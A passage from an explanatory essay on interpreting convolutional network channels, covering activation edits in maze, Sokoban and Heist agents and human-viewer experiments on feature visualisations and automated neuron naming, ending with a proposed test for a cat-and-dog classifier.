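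They measured success by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a target, which makes short and long paths comparable. On 13×13 mazes without real cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The difference compounds along a path, so a path of ten moves would succeed about 1.3% of the time at 0.647 per move and 2.6% at 0.695.

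Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so parts of the network outside the 11 channels must also carry information about the cheese.

In another experiment, the researchers ran the agent in a maze with and without cheese and recorded the difference in all of the layer's activations. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference had no effect on how often the agent went for the cheese, an asymmetry that one would have had no reason to expect from the plots.

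### Plans on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) examines a convolutional network that learned the game by trial and error. The network keeps its channels from one move to the next, so they also act as its memory. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpreting learned search* (2025), describes the experiments in detail.

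The network has three main layers with 32 channels each. Many channels show future moves. A channel for "push right" is strongly active at the squares from which the network will later push a box to the right, and other channels do the same for the other directions. Plotted together, these channels trace a box's planned route across the board. If two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, a separate channel stores the later move until the earlier one is over.

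Taufeeque and colleagues tried to label all 96 channels and reported how many they couldn't label, which the photo tutorials never do.

| What the channels show | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Planned pushes of boxes | 20 |
| Planned steps of the player | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No clear label | 21 |

The researchers first had to correct the plots because the patterns in the channels sit up to two squares away from the objects they refer to, and the distance differs between channels. They found each offset by trying 25 shifts and keeping the one that best matched the board and the future moves. Without this step, a viewer could easily have thought that a "push right" channel marks the wall next to the box.

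They then edited the channels to make the player take a different move than the network had chosen, and counted how often this worked across 10,000 moves.

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Planned pushes and steps together | 88.1% |
| Planned pushes of boxes | 86.3% |
| Planned steps of the player | 53.2% |

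The top two figures are weaker evidence than the 86.3% for planned pushes. They come from channels right before the output, where almost any correct description of the channels would allow good control. The planned-push channels describe a plan, which the rest of the network still has to turn into a move. The figure for the player's steps is low because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

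Taufeeque and colleagues also erased parts of the network's memory by replacing the stored values in some channels with values computed from the previous board alone, which removes any older plan. Doing this to all 59 channels that show routes cut the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen route channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

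Negative activations can also erase a plan. When a planned route runs into a wall, the channel becomes negative there, and the negative values spread back along the route. A plot that shows negative values as zero would hide this. The researchers found cases where a plan had faded sharply next to a negative square and made the activation at that square positive. This kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and 48.9% for channels that store near ones. On one board, the network then planned a route through the wall.

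In one case, the plots led Taufeeque and colleagues to a repair. The network was trained on 10×10 boards and fails on some much larger ones. Plots of the planned pushes on a 40×40 board showed the route fading with distance until it disappeared. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the stored channels by 1.2, the network solved the board. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations became chaotic.

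These results all come from one trained network, and the researchers don't claim to have explained it completely. For instance, they don't know what determines when it switches from one box to another.

### An agent with several goals

A master's student later tried to extend the maze results to a game called Heist, in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then reach a gem. The network has five convolutional layers and is smaller than the one in the cheese experiments. The obvious guess was that it would have separate channels for the blue key, the green key and so on.

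To check, the student put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor. The same channels in the later layers responded to all four, with similar changes over time but different average levels. A plot of one such channel would show where a goal is, but a viewer would need the absolute values to tell which goal. Chollet's colour recipe would remove much of that information because it subtracts each channel's mean.

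Changing the activation levels in one late layer changed the agent's goal. Without any change, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time in a cross-shaped maze without locks. When the student added 4.8 to every activation in that layer, it went to the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only in 52% of trials.

Strongly negative areas in the plots covered the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and faded as it collected the keys. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of the cross sent the agent to the fourth arm every time, although all the paths were still open.

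These channels could have been polysemantic, like the whisker-and-wheel channel, so the student used a sparse autoencoder to look for separate features in them. This is a small extra network that rewrites the activations x at each position as a longer list of numbers f, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = max(0, W · x + b)

rebuilt x = V · f + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the rebuilt activations accurate while keeping the sum of the numbers in f small. As a result, f tends to contain mostly zeros, with each remaining number standing for one feature.

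In the earlier example, whiskers gave (1, 0) in channels A and B, wheels gave (0, 1) and leaves gave (1, 1). An autoencoder with three entries could give each feature its own direction of length 1. It could then represent leaves as a whisker entry of 1 plus a wheel entry of 1, with a penalty of 2, or as a single leaf entry of √2, with a penalty of about 1.4. The second penalty is smaller, so if leaves are common enough, training should favour giving them their own entry, even though no channel is devoted to them.

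The autoencoders for Heist had four times as many entries as the layer had channels. The network kept nearly all of its performance when run on their rebuilt activations, so the autoencoders lost little of the information it needed. But as with the channels, a single entry could redirect the agent to several different objects, depending on its value. Most of these redirections needed values beyond the normal range, so they are better evidence of what the weights allow than of how the network usually works.

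The failure to separate the goals suggests that the network shares channels between them, though autoencoders can also fail for other reasons. Taufeeque and colleagues found that autoencoders also worked poorly on the Sokoban network, even though many of its channels were already easy to label.

The Heist network may have developed shared channels because it had several goals, but it also differs from the cheese network in size and training. Its first layer contained specialised channels, including five that identified the blue key with over 90% accuracy. Whether channels have separate meanings can evidently depend on the layer as well as the game.

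### Why boards suit the method

Every object on a game board occupies a known square, and the channels preserve its position. A computer can therefore compare a channel with the cheese's position in thousands of mazes, as it could with the hinges in the frame drawings. It can also move the cheese without changing anything else, whereas moving a cat's ear in a photograph would also change the outline of the head, the fur and the background behind it.

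The maze network's choice of move also depends on where the cheese is, so a bright square in the wrong place should send the agent the wrong way. In the last convolutional layer of the cat-and-dog network, moving a bright spot would not change the score, because the score depends only on each channel's average. Adding a new spot would change the score by a predictable amount. For example, changing one of a channel's 49 activations from 0 to 5.5 raises the channel's average by about 0.11, which changes the score by about 0.11 times the channel's weight.

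One small classifier labels drawings of frames as stable or unstable, and the second channel of its first layer supposedly detects hinges. Someone could test this with two drawings of the same quadrilateral, one with hinged corners (unstable) and one with rigid corners (stable). They would run the network on the hinged drawing but replace the second channel's activations with those from the rigid drawing. If that channel supplies the information about hinges, the label should change to "stable". If the label doesn't change, another channel may carry the same information. The first layer has only four channels, so a computer could try all 16 combinations of swapped channels on every pair of drawings.

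## Experiments with human viewers

Editing a channel can test a name already proposed for it, but measuring how often people propose the right name requires experiments with people. No published experiment seems to have shown participants raw channel plots and scored what they said about them, though one may exist in the teaching literature. Researchers have run such experiments using other images to represent a channel, usually the photographs that activate it most, and nearly always on networks much larger than the cat-and-dog classifier.

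### Students using CNN Explainer

The closest study with actual channel plots accompanied CNN Explainer, the browser tool that displays a ten-class network. The network takes 64×64 pictures and labels 70.8% of its validation pictures correctly. Wang and colleagues recruited 16 students, who on average rated their knowledge of convolutional networks at 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 5. Each student joined a video call, heard a short introduction, and then explored the tool while thinking aloud. The sessions lasted about 50 minutes and ended with an interview and a questionnaire with seven-point scales. The average rating was above 6 on every question except how easy the tool was to understand.

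The study measured whether students enjoyed the tool and felt it helped them learn. The researchers didn't ask the students to name channels or check whether such names were correct. They list a quantitative study of learning as future work.

Some students started to interpret the network. One gave it a photograph of a pizza with bell peppers, and it assigned a probability of 0.71 to "bell pepper" and 0.2 to "ladybug". He suggested that a red dot might explain the ladybug score. Recolouring the dot would have tested this. Another student correctly predicted that a red pepper would produce high values in the red input channel. That channel is the red part of the photograph, so the prediction didn't involve anything the network had learned.

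### Choosing between two photographs

Someone who understands a channel should be able to predict which photographs excite it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using 45 channels from nine layers of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly excite a channel and nine that drive its average activation far below zero, then chose which of two new photographs also excites the channel. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

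Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part. They chose correctly in 92% of trials when the examples were real photographs and in 82% when they were feature visualisations. Without examples, they did little better than chance. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, an accuracy of *a* means that they know it in a fraction 2*a* − 1 of trials, which is 84% for photographs and 64% for feature visualisations.

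A second experiment used 80 channels from five layers and 23 people, 13 of them without relevant experience. The experts did not do measurably better than the others. The number of examples mattered more than expertise. With one photograph that strongly excited the channel and no negative examples, accuracy was 73%, and with one feature visualisation it was 64%. With the full set of 18 examples, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for feature visualisations. The result for feature visualisations was ten points lower than in the first experiment.

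The researchers also compared 9 channels hand-picked for their clear feature visualisations with 36 random ones. Accuracy was only slightly higher for the hand-picked channels. This is mild evidence that published examples from InceptionV1 aren't wildly unrepresentative, but the task may have been too easy to show a larger difference.

The task was easy because the photographs came from the extremes. Out of 50,000 photographs, the one that excited the channel was always among its top 110, and the other was always among its bottom 20. Photographs that excite a channel moderately never appeared. Three participants said the negative examples were important to their decisions. A channel plot made after ReLU hides most of the information that such examples provide.

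People can also choose correctly without having a name for the feature. Participants mentioned matching colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when people found the right photograph, and that they don't know how people did it.

Accuracy was fairly even across the nine layers, though slightly lower in the first and last. All nine come after InceptionV1's first few convolutional layers, so the experiment didn't cover simple filters like those in the first layer of the cat-and-dog network.

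Zimmermann and others later used the same kind of test to compare nine networks. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) explains that the score of a unit (a channel or a single neuron) in that study is the percentage of participants who pick the correct image. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that units were no easier to interpret in larger networks or in networks trained on more pictures, and that the newest networks seemed to do worse than older ones. Because the study compared large networks with even larger ones, it can't show whether very small classifiers are easy to interpret.

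### Covering part of a photograph

If all the examples for a channel show dogs, a participant will choose a dog over a car whether the channel responds to ears, fur or the lawns in the background. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore asked which part of a photograph the channel responds to in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about a sixth of the picture. They placed one square where it lowered the channel's average activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The main experiment involved 250 people on a crowdsourcing site, 50 for each kind of example, and 18 channels from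 nine layers of InceptionV1.

| Examples shown | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 82% | About 67% |
| Real photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | Not tested | 66–67% |

All kinds of examples helped, but only by about seven percentage points. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the small gain, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored just 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. Two rules that ignore the examples did nearly as well as people who had them. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, and so did always choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area.

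The blurred photographs are the closest thing in these experiments to a channel plot. They showed participants where to look, much as a bright patch in a plot does, but this didn't improve accuracy. A real channel plot also shows weaker responses and places with no response. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people can work out what a channel responds to just from knowing where it responds.

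Performance varied a lot between channels. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, and clearly worse than chance on another. They also did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Agreement between participants was modest, at no more than 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

How well people do without examples also depends on which units the researchers test. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used a similar task to test the output units of large classifiers, where each unit stands for a class. In a pilot with 42 people, even the control group was right 83% of the time, presumably because they guessed that covering the main object would lower the unit's output. Without a control group, a score of 83% would have looked like strong evidence that the visualisations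 helped. The researchers moved one of the squares before running the main study with 191 people.

### Looking for object detectors

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) reported that a network trained only to label scenes, such as bedrooms, also learns single channels that reliably detect objects, such as lamps. In the experiment, people labeled the 60 images that most strongly activated each channel. A channel counted as a detector if more than 75% of its images fitted one label.

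In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether units in AlexNet act as object detectors. They generated 100 artificial images for each of 3,299 units and asked 333 volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Five or six people judged each set, and those who answered "yes" also had to name the object.

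| Layer of AlexNet | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Class scores | 71.2% | 59.3% |

The question has no correct answer, so there is no chance level. But if each person had said "yes" to a random 21.7% of the fifth convolutional layer's 256 channels, fewer than 1% of the channels would have received a "yes" from at least 80% of people. People therefore did agree on some channels, about 11, and they gave these channels similar names. The name matched the class of the photograph that activated the channel most strongly only about a third of the time, though this figure is very uncertain with so few channels.

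This doesn't mean that 96% of the channels are meaningless. The instructions told people to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a channel that detected stripes perfectly would have counted as a failure.

Gale and colleagues also checked whether neurons that look like object detectors behave like them. Of the 60 photographs that most excite one neuron in the first fully connected layer, 59 show a monarch butterfly. But the neuron outputs exactly zero for 72 of the 1,241 monarchs in the full set of photographs. At the threshold that best separates monarchs from other images, more than 99% of the photographs above it don't show a monarch.

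That last figure sounds worse than it is, because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the 721,536 photographs. If a unit fired for 90% of monarchs and only 5% of other photographs, about 97% of the photographs that made it fire would show something else. If a unit in the cat-and-dog network fired for 90% of cats and 5% of dogs, and half of the photographs showed cats, only about 5% of the photographs that made it fire would show dogs. Error rates from a network with a thousand classes therefore don't apply to one with two.

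### Combining channels before showing them

A single channel may be hard to name because its feature is spread over several channels, as in the earlier example with whiskers and wheels. Anyone can plot a combination of channels as in a class heatmap, by multiplying each channel's plot by a weight and adding up the results.

Non-negative matrix factorisation is one way to find the weights for combining channels. It arranges a layer's activations in a table with a row for each position in each photograph and a column for each channel. It then approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. One lists the channel weights for each combination, and the other records how strongly each combination is present at each position. These strengths can be drawn as a picture.

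*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used experiments with human viewers to compare single neurons with combinations of neurons found by methods such as sparse autoencoders. An earlier version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), concludes that combinations are the better basis for interpretation and finds that the features they capture contribute more to the network's decisions.

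This agrees with Fong and Vedaldi's result that combinations of channels usually match labelled concepts better than single channels. But it may not hold for every small network, since autoencoders did little to clarify the Heist and Sokoban networks.

### Three people describing the same channel

When people describe a channel in their own words, researchers can check whether the descriptions agree. The largest collection of such descriptions comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced MILAN, a program that writes descriptions of units. To train it, the researchers paid people to describe units from seven networks, with three people per unit. Each person saw the 15 images that activated the unit most strongly, masked to show only the regions where the unit was active. The collection has more than 50,000 descriptions, according to *DeViL* (2023).

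Such an image is roughly a photograph with a channel plot laid over it, so this task is closer to reading plots than the two-photograph test is. But the mask shows only whether the activation was high, not how high, and the images are again the most extreme ones. People were also told to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions", which allowed for regions that showed different things. That is a fair way to handle polysemantic channels, but it means that people described the contents of the regions rather than guessing which property the channel responds to.

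Most descriptions took about 30 seconds. The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words in two sentences. BERTScore gives partial credit for different words with similar meanings. However, it has no obvious chance level, like the 50% in a choice between two pictures, so it is hard to say what counts as good agreement.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) also asked people to describe features. One set of example descriptions was "black fur, Canid eyes, facial fur, black and white, head region". Each could correctly describe a dog's face, but they imply different responses to a white dog or a black cat. People agreed more when the images contained only a few prominent objects. By that standard, people should agree strongly about line drawings, whether or not their descriptions are right. For example,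 five people looking at the second channel of the frame classifier might all call it a hinge detector when it only responds to red.

### Scoring names by computer

MILAN learned from these descriptions to name units automatically. *CoSy* (2024) describes how it chooses between candidate descriptions s. In simplified form, it picks the one with the highest value of

log p(s | masked images) − λ · log p(s)

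where p(s) is how common the description is in general and λ sets how heavily that counts. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.2 given the images and 0.1 in general, while "striped fur" has 0.05 and 0.001. With λ = 1, "striped fur" wins, because the images make it 50 times as likely as usual and "animals" only twice as likely. Without the second term, MILAN would choose "animals".

The scoring of names also favors vague answers. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compared three naming programs by how closely their names matched human descriptions. A fake program that called every unit "depictions" beat all three. The human descriptions vary so much that a word loosely related to all of them scores better than a specific name. The ranking of the three real programs reversed completely when the researchers used a different measure of similarity.

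Asking people whether a name fits the images that most excite a unit doesn't solve this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that the resulting score measures only how many of those images fit the name, and ignores how many images fit the name but don't excite the unit. "Object" could therefore get a perfect score for any unit, and "monarch butterfly" could get a perfect or nearly perfect score for Gale and colleagues' neuron.

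A better score would measure how closely activations predicted from the unit's name match the real ones, including for images that barely activate the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* describes such a test for language models, in which another language model makes the predictions.

Network Dissection, which Gale and colleagues also examined, compares channel plots directly with labelled images. It marks the positions where a channel is strongly active, then divides their overlap with a labelled concept by the total area the two cover. If the result is above 0.04, the channel is named after the concept. For example, if the active area and the object each cover ten squares and share one, the result is 1/19, or about 0.05, so the channel gets the name even though nine tenths of its active area is outside the object. Gale and colleagues looked at the channels with the highest scores for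 "bus" in three networks. None met the older criterion, which requires the object to appear in over 75% of the 60 images that activate the channel most strongly.

Recent work has made human checks much cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdsourcing to compare five naming methods and reduced the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations performed best by a clear margin. It describes a unit as a weighted mix of concepts instead of giving it a single name, so its lead is what one would expect if many units respond to several things. Researchers are now applying the same kind of evaluation to combinations of channels. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders for images and adds a computer captioning step to the automatic evaluation.

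### From photographs to channel plots

The scores from these experiments probably don't predict how well people read the plots of a small classifier. In the tests on InceptionV1, the correct answer depended on a channel's average over the whole picture, whereas people mostly use channel plots to see where a channel responds. The participants also saw images selected for the channel, while someone following a tutorial plots whatever photograph they have. A fourth-layer channel of the cat-and-dog network may show one faint patch or nothing for that photograph.

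The shortcuts may work even better on small networks. For photographs, choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time. For handwritten digits, a participant could choose the copy that showed more of the stroke, and would rarely be wrong if the channel responds to strokes at all.

Some lessons about method carry over. Students could serve as participants, since experts did no better on the two-photograph test. A group that sees no examples is essential, and showing the others several examples is much better than showing them one. The test photographs should include some that activate the channel only moderately, because a correct name for the channel and a nearly correct one lead to different predictions for those photographs.

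### A test for the cat-and-dog network

A direct test could use ten random channels from each of the network's five convolutional layers. For each channel, participants would study six random photographs and the channel's output for each, plotted on the same colour scale, and write down what they think the channel responds to.

Viewers would then see a new photograph without its plot and choose which of two outlined patches produces the higher activation. Each patch should be as large as the channel's receptive field, so the 3-pixel patches of the first layer would have to be magnified. A program can choose randomly among pairs with different activations, so that viewers see small differences as well as large ones. It should also report how many channels were excluded because they were blank on too many photographs.

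Several groups of participants would answer the questions, with different preparation.

| Preparation | What the group's score would show |
|---|---|
| Six photographs with their plots | How well people can use the plots |
| The same photographs without plots | How far guessing from the photographs gets them |
| The photographs with plots of another channel from the same layer | Whether any plot helps, even a wrong one |
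| Only a name written by someone who saw the plots | How much of the useful information is in the name |
| Plots from an untrained copy, with questions about that copy | Whether training makes channels easier to predict |

The names need to be tested on a separate group of participants because people may learn something from the plots that they can't put into words. If participants who see the plots are right 80% of the time and those who see only the names are right 60%, the plots are useful but the names are poor. A name like "depictions" would give no advantage over guessing from the photographs. Testing the names this way also avoids having to decide whether "ear" and "pointed outline" are similar enough to count as agreement, because the better name is the one that leads to more correct answers.

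With 20 answers per channel, each group would give 1,000 answers. If the true accuracy varies by about 15 percentage points from channel to channel, the overall average would be uncertain by about 5 points either way. The average for a single layer, with ten channels, would be uncertain by about 11 points. Adding channels would therefore be more useful than adding participants.

People might predict the outputs of first-layer channels equally well in trained and untrained networks, since random filters also respond to edges. The result for the fifth layer is harder to predict. If plots of a fifth-layer channel helped people no more than plots of the wrong channel, textbooks would have little reason to ask students to look for features such as ears in them.

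A study of the frame classifier could include every channel. Its questions should compare two patches that each contain a mark, such as a red hinge and a black one, because if one patch were blank, people could often answer correctly without knowing anything about the channel.
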